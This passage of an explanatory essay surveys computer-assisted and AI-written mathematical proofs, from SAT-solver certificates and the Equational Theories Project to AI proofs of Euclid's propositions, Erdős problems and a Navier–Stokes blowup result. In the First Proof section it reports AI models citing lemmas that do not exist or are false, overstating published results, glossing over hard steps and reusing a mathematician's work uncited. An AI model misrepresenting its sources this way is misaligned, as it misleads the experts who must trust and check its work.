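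They split the problem into a million cubes, each fixing between 12 and 49 variables, and then split each cube again. The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores. The certificate was almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes when compressed, so they published a 68-gigabyte file that records only how to split the problem. Anyone can use this file to rebuild the full certificate in about 13,000 processor hours.

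*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a later check by a formally verified program. The check confirmed that the million cases cover everything and that each is impossible, provided the formula correctly represents the question. The program that wrote the formula has only 19 lines, so a person can check it.

Heule and colleagues also found part of a reason. After fixing the colour of 2,520, they looked for numbers that have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824, and found 2,304 of them. The numbers 5,180 and 5,865 always share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 always share the other. But

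5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

so 7,825 can't have either colour. This is exactly how 5 failed in the small example. There, however, once 1 had a colour, three short steps explained the colours of 2, 3 and 4, whereas here the explanation is an enormous search. Most numbers are also not fixed in this way. One valid colouring leaves more than 1,500 of the numbers that occur in triples free to take either colour.

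### Keller's cubes and empty hexagons

In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if equal cubes, all facing the same way, fill n-dimensional space without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a complete face. In the plane, the cubes are squares and the faces are edges. Oskar Perron proved the conjecture up to dimension 6 in 1940, and John Mackey showed in 2002 that it fails from dimension 8 onwards. In *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019), Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver to prove it in dimension 7, the only remaining case.

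Before a solver could help, people had to reduce an infinite question to a finite one. They showed that it is enough to consider tilings that repeat every two cube widths, with cube positions at multiples of 1/s for a suitable whole number s. Each cube's position is then given by a list of n whole numbers from 0 to 2s − 1. Two cubes don't overlap if their lists differ by exactly s, one full width, in some coordinate. If the lists also differ in a second coordinate, the cubes don't share a complete face. A counterexample in dimension n is then a set of 2ⁿ lists in which every pair meets both conditions.

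For n = 2 and s = 2, a counterexample needs four such lists. The list (0,0) is joined only to (2,1), (2,2), (2,3), (1,2) and (3,2), and no two of these are joined to each other. By symmetry, the same is true of every list, so no three lists are all joined to one another. For n = 7, Andrzej Kisielewicz and Magdalena Łysakowska had shown that checking s = 3 is enough, so the question was whether any 128 of the 6⁷ = 279,936 lists are all joined to one another. The margin may be small, because the largest such set for s = 2 has 124 lists.

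The formula for s = 3 has 39,424 variables and 200,320 clauses. Standard ways of exploiting symmetry would have needed a few years of processor time for this case and much longer for s = 4 and s = 6, which the team also wanted to settle. The team instead adapted an argument by Perron. Of the 128 cubes, 64 must have a first coordinate below s. If you ignore that coordinate, these 64 cubes tile six-dimensional space, where the conjecture is true, so two of them share a complete face there. After relabelling the coordinates, one can therefore assume that the 128 cubes include those at (0,0,0,0,0,0,0) and (s,1,0,0,0,0,0). A further argument fixes most of a third cube's coordinates, which left a search that the solver could finish.

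*Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) reports that the certificates for all three values of s total 224 gigabytes. A formally verified checker confirmed them, and the team also mechanically checked many of the symmetry arguments. But the step that uses dimension 6 is very hard to express as a formula, so the 2019 paper gives an ordinary written proof of it.

In 2024 Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher proved the empty hexagon theorem, which says that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Mark Overmars had already found a set of 29 points with no such hexagon. Heule and Scheucher encoded the problem as a formula without coordinates. Its main variables record, for each three points, whether going from one to the next turns left or right. Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues then used Lean to prove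 that this formula correctly represents the geometric question, which a certificate alone doesn't show.

### One value by solver, every value by Tao

The Paul Erdős sequence problem that AlphaEvolve got stuck on has both a solver proof and a human proof. The discrepancy of a sequence of +1s and −1s is the largest absolute value that can be reached by adding the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, for any step d and any stopping point. Erdős conjectured in the 1930s that every such infinite sequence has infinite discrepancy.

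For discrepancy 1, a proof fits in a paragraph. For any step d, terms d and 2d must cancel, then terms 3d and 4d, and so on. Suppose term 1 is +1. Then term 2 is −1 and term 4 is +1 (steps 1 and 2). Term 3 must cancel term 4, so it is −1, and term 6 must cancel term 3, so it is +1. Similarly, term 5 is −1, term 10 is +1 and term 9 is −1. With step 3, terms 9 and 12 must cancel, so term 12 is +1. But with step 6, terms 6 and 12 must cancel, so term 12 is −1. No sequence of length 12 works, which agrees with the limit given in *On the Erdos Discrepancy Problem* (2014).

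For discrepancy 2 the limit is nearly a hundred times larger. Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, used a solver to find a valid sequence of length 1,160 and to prove that none of length 1,161 exists. Anyone can check the sequence quickly, but the certificate for 1,161 takes up 13 gigabytes, which they compared to the whole of Wikipedia. To try to understand the proof, they looked at which clauses it needed and found that steps up to 358, rather than all steps up to 387, are enough to produce the contradiction. They weren't sure whether this would help anyone find a human proof.

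Tao (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, proved the conjecture for every value. His proof can be summarised in three steps:

- A counterexample would lead to a random function f that is completely multiplicative, meaning that f(mn) = f(m)f(n), and whose sums stay bounded on average. Its values are complex numbers of size 1. This step came from Polymath5, an open online collaboration.
- By a theorem that Tao had recently proved, such a function would usually have to imitate a Dirichlet character, a periodic multiplicative function, apart from a slowly changing twist.
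- The sums of any such imitation grow without limit, which is a contradiction.

A simple example shows why the last step is plausible. The repeating pattern +1, −1, 0 is a Dirichlet character, and its sums never exceed 1 in size for any step. But every third term is 0, which the problem doesn't allow. The simplest way to fill these gaps is to give term 3m the same value as term m. The sum of the first n terms is then the number of 1s when n is written in base 3. For n = 13, which is 111 in base 3, the sum is 3, and for n = 40, which is 1111, it is 4. The sums are now unbounded, although they grow very slowly.

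Tao's proof therefore shows what a sequence of low discrepancy has to look like and why its discrepancy cannot stay low. The argument also covers sequences of unit vectors in any number of dimensions. The solver's certificate contains no comparable argument that would carry over to discrepancy 3. For that case, the solver found a sequence of length 13,000 but could not prove that a longest one exists. *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties* (Konev and Lisitsa, 2014) does establish an exact limit of 127,645, but only for multiplicative sequences.

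Nobody can get the number 1,161 from Tao's proof. He expected any explicit bound from it to be far too weak to match the known examples, and he cites the solver's result as a numerical example. People learnt more from the long sequences that computer searches found than from the proof that no longer ones exist. According to *Erdős and Arithmetic Progressions* (2015), the very long sequences of discrepancy 2 found by experiment had a noticeable multiplicative structure, which made it natural to study multiplicative sequences, as Erdős had also considered them important.

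### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, applied automated deduction to millions of small problems about magmas. More than fifty people took part, and *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one, with no further rules. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The project took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and set out to determine, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first implies the second.

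Some implications between laws are easy to prove or refute. If x ◇ y is the average of the numbers x and y, the order doesn't matter but the bracketing does, so the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law. If a law has x alone on the left and no x on the right, the right-hand side stays the same whatever x is, so a magma satisfying the law can have only one element. 1,496 of the laws force a magma to have a single element, though often for less obvious reasons.

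About 37 per cent of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, because the rest follow by chaining implications together or reversing the order of the operation. Automated provers could supply all the direct proofs. Computers also refuted most of the false implications by testing small multiplication tables or simple formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by. The paper gives no exact share for the automated tools, but within weeks only 362 implications were still open, less than 0.002 per cent. About two dozen false implications each needed a delicate construction, and the hardest took months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. The language models available to participants helped very little with these. By April 2025 Lean had checked enough results to determine all 22 million answers.

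Lean was useful partly because the provers are easy to misuse. Participants sometimes left out a quantifier ("for all") when they typed in a problem, and a prover then correctly proved the wrong statement. This produced false proofs of the one implication that is still open, which concerns only finite magmas.

Some computer proofs became easier to understand. One of the laws that force a single element is

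x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z)

and people had found all the known proofs of this with computer help. The project turned one of them into a version that people can read. In other cases, the order of events decided what people learnt. For one difficult law, participants developed a theory in which every expression has a unique factorisation, rather like whole numbers and primes. Later, somebody found small finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary for the original question. Had these turned up first, Bolan and colleagues write, nobody would have found the theory. They also suspect that by using automated provers so early, they missed more interesting proofs that people could have read.

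The finished table may contain patterns that nobody has explained. When the participants trained a small neural network on 1 per cent of the implications, it predicted the rest with 99.3 per cent accuracy. They doubt that chaining implications together fully explains this accuracy.

### Why these proofs are hard to understand

Length is only part of what makes these proofs hard to understand. McCune's proof of the Robbins conjecture was short enough to check by hand and still needed years of rewriting. EQP, the program that found it, kept an equation because it was short enough and matched other equations, whereas a person would introduce a new concept and give a reason for each step. Heule and colleagues describe solver proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information".

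A proof's size in terabytes doesn't measure how complicated the theorem is. The Pythagorean triples proof took up almost 200 terabytes in one format and 389 in the format used for a later check. Better rules for splitting the problem cut the estimated computing time from 300,000 hours to 35,000. Yu and Jia, who fear a mathematics that humans can't understand, use the 200-terabyte proof as a prominent example. But its size mostly reflects how the solver worked, and a different method might give a much shorter proof.

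The encoding and the symmetry arguments do contain human insight, though how much varies. In Keller's problem, people reduced infinitely many tilings to one finite graph and used the six-dimensional theorem to fix the first cubes. The encoding of the Pythagorean triples problem is almost a direct translation of the question. In both cases the insight explains why a finite search is enough, but not why the search finds nothing.

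These proofs show little sign of an alien concept. No idea seems to carry over from one problem to the next, and a solver that had settled discrepancy 2 could not settle discrepancy 3. Some of the exact numbers may have no general idea behind them. The discrepancy problem suggests that a general theorem can have a proof people understand even if an exact limit such as 1,160 has no explanation beyond the search. Similarly, somebody may yet find a readable proof that every two-colouring of the whole numbers contains a Pythagorean triple in one colour, but it may not explain the number 7,825.

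Heule and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that the same is true for any number of colours, but with proofs that grow so quickly that the general statement cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. This is speculation, and nobody has shown that even the theorem about 7,825 lacks a short proof.

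## How proofs written by language models differ from human proofs

Unlike EQP and the SAT solvers, language models train on huge amounts of human mathematics, which might lead them to prove things the way people do. Whether they do also depends on what later training rewards.

### What the training rewards

AlphaProof, the system that formalised a proof about Kakeya sets, works in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it learns. People have written relatively little mathematics in Lean, so the team first had a version of Google's Gemini model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean statements. AlphaProof then searches for a sequence of Lean steps that proves or disproves each statement. The team uses each proof that Lean accepts to train the language model that suggests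 the steps, which helps with harder problems later. The learning method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.

At the 2024 Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, although people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and some solutions took up to three days. The method was published in Nature in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), its developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of hard problems. AlphaProof's reward depends on Lean accepting the proof, and Google DeepMind's account mentions no reward for clarity to human readers.

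A general reasoning model, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, writes ordinary mathematical prose instead. It is harder to say what such a model is rewarded for, but rewarding a correct final answer is easy to automate. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark whose answers are whole numbers or formulas is easy to grade by program and therefore suits reinforcement learning. Such a reward ignores the argument. Asked for the largest number that divides n³ − n for every whole number n, a model gets the same reward for answering 6 whether it factored the formula or guessed after trying a few values. A proof has no final answer to compare, and experts still have to grade proofs at the research level.

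### Euclid's propositions proved again

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have a style of their own by asking them to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite: Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions (general axioms such as "the whole is greater than the part") and all earlier propositions. It had to write a proof and list every item it used. The researchers compared these lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation.

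Together, the lists form a graph of the whole set of proofs. Each proposition, definition or axiom is a point, and an arrow runs from each proposition to every item its proof cites.

| | Heath | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows in the graph | 1,889 | about 3,575 | over 4,900 | over 4,900 |
| Share of citations that go to definitions and axioms | 13% | about 40% | 40% | 47.5% |
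| Average words per proof | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |
| Proofs that take a different route from Heath's | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |

Li and colleagues measured the similarity of two proofs of the same proposition by dividing the number of items cited in both by the number of different items cited in either. If a person cites three theorems and a model cites the same three plus three definitions, the similarity is 3/6 = 0.5. The similarity averaged about 0.37 between Opus and Heath and 0.68 between two runs of Opus. Even when the models cited other propositions, they tended to cite earlier ones in the book than Heath does.

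An AI judge sorted the proofs by route, and two experts checked all the errors it reported and a sample of the proofs it classed as taking a different route. The share of Opus's proofs that took a different route rose from 10 per cent for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69 per cent for those with the longest.

For each proposition where Opus took a different route, the researchers collected the items that only the AI proof cites and the items that only the human proof cites. They then checked whether any item cites another in the same collection. This was true for 76.9 per cent of the AI-only collections but only 29.5 per cent of the human-only ones. They interpret this to mean that a person cites a few finished theorems that don't depend on one another, whereas a model rebuilds a chain of reasoning from more basic items. In support, they found that on average 47 per cent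 of the AI-only items are results on which the theorems in Heath's proof directly or indirectly depend.

One example is Proposition 18 of Book V of Euclid's Elements, which says that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. Euclid argues by contradiction. If the claim is false, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : x for some x other than d. Suppose x is smaller than d. One earlier proposition gives a : b = (c + d − x) : x, and another then gives c : d = (c + d − x) : x. Since c + d − x is greater than c, a third proposition makes x greater than d, contradicting the assumption. A similar argument rules out an x greater than d.

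The AI proof cites none of these three propositions and works from Euclid's definition of equal ratios. By that definition, a : b = c : d means that, for all whole numbers m and n, comparing ma with nb gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing mc with nd. The rest is a direct check of a few lines. If n is greater than m, comparing m(a + b) with nb is the same as comparing ma with (n − m)b, and the same holds for c and d. Otherwise, m(a + b) is always greater than nb, and m(c + d) is always greater than nd. Although it builds from the ground up, this proof is arguably the more enlightening of the two, and it doesn't need Euclid's unproved assumption that a suitable x exists.

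Li and colleagues suggest that people prove theorems partly to save themselves future work, while nothing leads a model to favor the later items when it receives all the usable ones in one long list. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference. Li and colleagues also suspect that long chains of basic steps make AI proofs harder to read, but they did not measure how hard readers found the proofs.

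Some of the numbers look stronger than they are. The AI-only collections average 6.3 items and the human-only ones 2.9, and larger collections are more likely to contain a link. Among collections of at least three items, the gap shrinks to 83.5 against 57.4 per cent. The researchers also counted the AI links in the AI's own graph, which has nearly twice as many arrows as Heath's, and comparing collections of similar size doesn't correct for that. Heath's references omit many definitions, whereas the models were told to list everything they used, so part of the 40 per cent is a difference in citation practice. The similarity of 0.68 comes from comparing one model with itself. Different models also tended to resemble each other more than they resembled Heath, but nobody knows how similar two human authors would be.

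The researchers acknowledge that Heath is their only human baseline and that modern mathematics, or proofs in Lean, may give different results. The study is convincing evidence that these models spell out more than Heath does, but weaker evidence that they think of different proofs, since Fable 5.1 took a different route in only 34 of 465 cases.

### The unit distance proof

Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar saying that current AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". He was talking about OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a proof that experts understood within days.

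The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, a point has at most four neighbours at that distance. Erdős did better in 1946 by shrinking the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a grid point has 16 others at distance √65. Shrink the grid by a factor of √65, and every point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance 1. Shrinking it by √1,105 instead, where 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, gives 32. Multiplying by another new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number again, but requires a much larger grid. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit is about n^(4/3).

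The disproof generalises Erdős's grid. We can treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. Among these numbers, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has size 1, so adding it to any point moves that point by one unit. More pairs of factors give more unit steps.

Erdős got more pairs of factors by using more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. For example, 29 has one pair of factors, 5 + 2i and 5 − 2i. If we also allow √5, each of these factors splits again, and 29 has two pairs. In a large enough system, a single suitable prime can have as many pairs as we like.

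Larger systems have two costs. Their numbers may be spread more thinly, and some of the factors may not correspond to actual numbers in the system. But a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich from 1964 provides an endless sequence of growing systems in which both costs stay under control. Suppose each number in such a system corresponds to f complex numbers. The construction takes the numbers for which all f of these lie in a disc of fixed radius, and plots one of the f as a point in the plane. The resulting set has at most A^f points and at least ½(cA)^f unit distances, where A and c stay the same as f grows. Using higher powers of the fixed prime creates more steps of size 1, which makes it possible to get c above 1. Then

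number of unit distances ≥ ½(cA)^f ≥ ½ · n^(1+ε), with ε = log c / log A

which contradicts the conjecture, because ε does not shrink as n grows.

OpenAI's model wrote the proof in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve its presentation. Nine mathematicians, including Shankar, Will Sawin and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, rewrote it in a few pages. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) adds comments from each of the nine. The model had used many primes and had to balance their number against the drawbacks, but Sawin noticed that one prime is enough. Shankar called the proof very "human", and Daniel Litt quickly convinced himself that it was correct. According to Victor Wang, one or two graduate courses in algebraic number theory are enough to follow the short version. The Lean version in *Beyond the Library*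 (2026) takes 14,831 lines and still assumes two earlier results.

The main tools already existed in algebraic number theory, a field far from the geometry of points in the plane. Alon and colleagues trace the method for producing numbers of size 1 to an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and other mathematicians had already used such towers of number systems to build codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit in this problem. Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work.

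Sawin explains why people had missed the idea. If you fix any one number system and let the region of the plane grow, you get Erdős's bound again, so the calculation gives no hint that larger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a family of number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow but found that daunting. Most people working on the problem were also trying to prove the conjecture, since Erdős believed it.

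Gowers measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. Here the list seems short: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and let the number systems grow while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin thought the last hint would help a great deal, though perhaps not enough to make the rest an exercise. Wood believes the same experts could have found a counterexample with similar effort, but that nobody would have had a reason to bring them together.

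The idea was therefore one that people were unlikely to have but could understand. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such ideas from concepts that people lack altogether. The rewritten proof gives an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The result was "reused" within days in Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), which raised ε to about 0.014, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). Thomas Bloom asked whether the result improved our understanding of discrete geometry and gave only a "moderated yes", because it doesn't introduce new geometric tools.

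### A one-page proof for Erdős Problem 1196

Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had refuted the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. But a few weeks earlier, a model had solved Erdős Problem 1196, which required a proof. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no member divides another. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement.

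People had worked on this problem for 60 years, and according to Physics World they had started from Erdős's framing, which used probability. The model started differently, and its proof took less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a proof from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume of perfect proofs. Mathematicians later rewrote and reused the argument.

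Such a fresh approach was unusual. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, writes that the systems mostly reworked techniques from the existing literature, including in some of the earlier solutions that Price found with Kevin Barreto. Experts can often read such solutions quickly because they already know the method, so quick reading alone is weak evidence that a machine's solution contains a good new idea.

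### What referees found in the First Proof test

Wood pointed out that famous successes also hide the failures. The First Proof project gives a more balanced sample. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas for larger works. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but didn't make the proofs public until a week later.

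The organisers did not grade the responses formally. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that about five of the proofs from OpenAI's model seemed correct, and about six from Google's Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one. Together the two models had solved as many as eight of the ten problems, at least in part. In the organisers' own tests, the best public models had proved only two. Litt was impressed, but said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would overstate a published result they cited, or make a crucial mistake that was buried in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that nobody who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes.

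A second set of ten problems in June had proper referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built programs that call public models many times. Thirty experts took part, and at least two of them judged each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. Seven problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best single system solved six, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

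The referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes with no more than a reference to "standard arguments". As in the Euclid study, the models spelled out what a person would skip, but here, with the whole literature available, they also relied on theorems that don't exist. In a probability problem, two systems based their proofs on lemmas that don't seem to appear in the published papers they cited for them. One of these lemmas was false, and a slightly weaker form of another is still an open conjecture.

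Three systems correctly solved a geometry problem by adapting an earlier proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them reused the labels from his proof without citing his paper. But one system solved a problem about random differential equations by a new approach that impressed the referees.

Readability varied just as much. For a problem in computability theory, one solution was so pedantic that the referees had trouble following its reasoning, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human solution. None of the solutions to Schwartz's problem included a figure, though mathematicians in that field need figures to follow the constructions. The referees still found the notation in one of these solutions surprisingly easy to understand once they had disentangled it.

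By October the best systems were making far fewer mistakes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in a third set of ten problems, with human solutions of up to twelve pages, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra seven. Three other systems solved four, three and none. An incorrect proof could now receive a negative score, to reflect the time referees spend reading it, while a blank answer scored zero. The system that solved three left five problems blank, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

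A correct proof can still be difficult for an expert to absorb. The blog post *Even more on AI and math* describes how GPT-5.5 Pro solved a problem in theoretical computer science that its author had posed in 2015. The proof was more than seven pages long and looked well written, but it introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. The author, who works in that field, suspected the proof was correct but could not keep all of it in mind. He or she decided it would be easier to find a new proof, which was two pages long and proved slightly more. The AI proof had helped mainly by indicating which answer to aim for.

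## The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026: from unreadable to partly explained

Nobody found a similarly short replacement for OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, so experts had to analyze it part by part. By November 2026, two of them had rewritten all of it, and three others had used its structure to prove a new theorem.

### A fluid that starts at rest and reaches unlimited speed

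The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If the fluid has constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force. The left-hand side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves along. The second equation means that fluid squeezed in one direction must stretch in another.

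Viscosity smooths out differences in velocity. The open question was whether it always does so fast enough to prevent a singularity, a moment at which the speed grows beyond any limit. The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that it does not. For every viscosity ν > 0 there are a force and a flow with these properties:

- The force is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order, even at the moment of the singularity. It is zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded period of time.
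- The fluid starts at rest. Its velocity is smooth at all times from t = 0 up to, but not including, t = 1, and is zero outside a bounded region.
- The total kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.
- The maximum speed has no limit as t approaches 1.

A smooth force of this kind has a maximum strength, so it can't simply push the fluid to infinite speed. The fluid's own motion has to concentrate the energy.

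The Clay Mathematics Institute offers the prize for a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, every smooth flow without an outside force stays smooth forever, in all of space (A) or in a periodic box (B). In statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings. OpenAI's theorem establishes C, and also D because the flow fits inside a bounded region. A and B are still open and could be true. Scientific American commented that the Clay problem is solved as written, but many experts think of it as the problem without a force, and some may call the solution a loophole.

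### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the proof came about. On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and decided to try an unreleased model on all the open ones. They ran copies of the model as agents that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message each other. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem, including all four Navier–Stokes statements.

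The agents first solved an easier problem. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to prove that a fluid without viscosity, which obeys the Euler equations, can develop a singularity with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents to the Navier–Stokes problem and gave them the Euler result. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (units of text), which NPR valued at $6–10 million at the prices of OpenAI's most advanced public model.

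After posing the question, people encouraged the groups of agents to try different approaches and used OpenAI's Codex to pass each group's best insights to the others. OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared this role to a bumble bee's, "cross-pollinating across different groups", in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. OpenAI says these prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results; if so, the proof counts as machine-found.

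The rumour seems to have started with a real but different result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been collaborating privately, using AI tools that included OpenAI's. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that they had found a singularity for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI knew far more about their work than it disclosed. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

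### Choosing the flow first and the force last

Any flow of constant density satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations if you choose the right force. That force, f, is the sum of the terms that don't otherwise balance, called the residual. If the flow reaches infinite speed, the residual normally becomes infinite too, so it isn't a smooth force. The difficulty is finding a flow that reaches infinite speed but whose enormous terms cancel so well that the residual stays smooth.

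The same thing happens with a single number y that changes over time. Suppose that y obeys the law dy/dt = y² + y + f, and let τ = 1 − t be the time left until the singularity. A natural first guess is y = 1/τ. Both dy/dt and y² are then 1/τ², so they cancel, but f must be −1/τ to balance the remaining term. Small corrections to y improve this:

| Choice of y | Force needed |
|---|---|
| 1/τ | −1/τ, which becomes infinite |
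| 1/τ − 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/τ − 1/2 + τ/12 | −τ²/144, which shrinks to zero |

In every row, y still becomes infinite at τ = 0. OpenAI's proof follows the same plan with velocity fields instead of numbers. It starts with a flow that has the right singularity, then adds corrections until the residual and all its derivatives vanish at the singular point faster than any power of τ.

### The contracting vortex

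The starting flow is a vortex that spins around a vertical axis and shrinks to a point. In its core, fluid spirals inwards and escapes along the axis, upwards in one half and downwards in the other. The fluid spins faster as it moves in, like a skater pulling in their arms. Without viscosity, halving a parcel's distance from the axis would double its rotational speed. Viscosity carries some of the rotation outwards, so the speed depends on the balance between viscosity and the inward flow.

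The core's dimensions and speeds scale as powers of τ, with exponents that involve a fixed number h between 0 and 1/100. The last column of the table shows what happens if h = 0.005 and the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000.

| Quantity | Proportional to | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | Divided by 100 |
| Height | τ^(1/2 − h) | Divided by 95 |
| Speed around and along the axis | τ^(−1/2 − h) | Multiplied by 105 |
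| Kinetic energy in the core | τ^(1/2 − 3h) | Divided by 87 |

The energy falls because the volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows. OpenAI compares the stretched core to spaghetti, but the core takes this shape extremely slowly. Duraiswami (2026) calculates in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* that the ratio of height to radius has grown only about 1.4-fold when τ reaches 10⁻¹⁵.

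The small number h is still essential. If h were 0, the speed would grow like τ^(−1/2), and earlier theorems rule out singularities of that kind for flows symmetric about an axis with no outside force. A positive h also makes viscosity along the axis weaker than viscosity across it by a factor of τ^(2h). This factor shrinks to zero, so the proof can first leave out viscosity along the axis and then add it back through a series of corrections.

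Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, and viscosity gradually spreads out its motion. This outer flow satisfies the equations exactly without any outside force. The problem is in the annulus, a ring-shaped region where the core meets the outer flow. The vortex could keep going only if momentum crossed the annulus at a rate that the vortex does not provide. An outside force would have to become infinite to make up the difference.

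### Pulses that carry the missing momentum

OpenAI's solution is to add pulses, short-lived bursts of fine ripples that run all the way round the annulus. Suppose a ripple adds an outward velocity of 2 cos φ and a velocity around the axis of 3 cos φ, where φ runs through many full turns. Both average to zero, but fluid moving outwards carries extra rotation and fluid moving inwards carries less than usual. The product of the two velocities, 6 cos² φ, averages to 3, so the ripple steadily carries rotation outwards even though it moves no fluid on average. Pulses can carry vertical momentum in the same way.

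The annulus needs a particular combination of the two kinds of momentum. For example, one family of pulses might carry them in the proportion (1, 1) and another in the proportion (1, −1). The amount each family contributes depends on the square of its pulses' amplitude, so it can't be negative. The pulses can therefore supply (3, 1), which is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), but not (1, 3), which would take −1 times the second family. The possible combinations form a wedge, which OpenAI calls the admissible stress cone, and the missing momentum has to lie inside it throughout the annulus.

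The shear, the rate at which the vortex's velocity changes with the radius, determines which proportions are available. The proof adjusts the shear by adding to the vortex a fine radial wave similar to sin(Nx)/N, a function that is never larger than 1/N but whose slope reaches 1 however large N is. The wave therefore changes the shear a great deal and the velocity very little.

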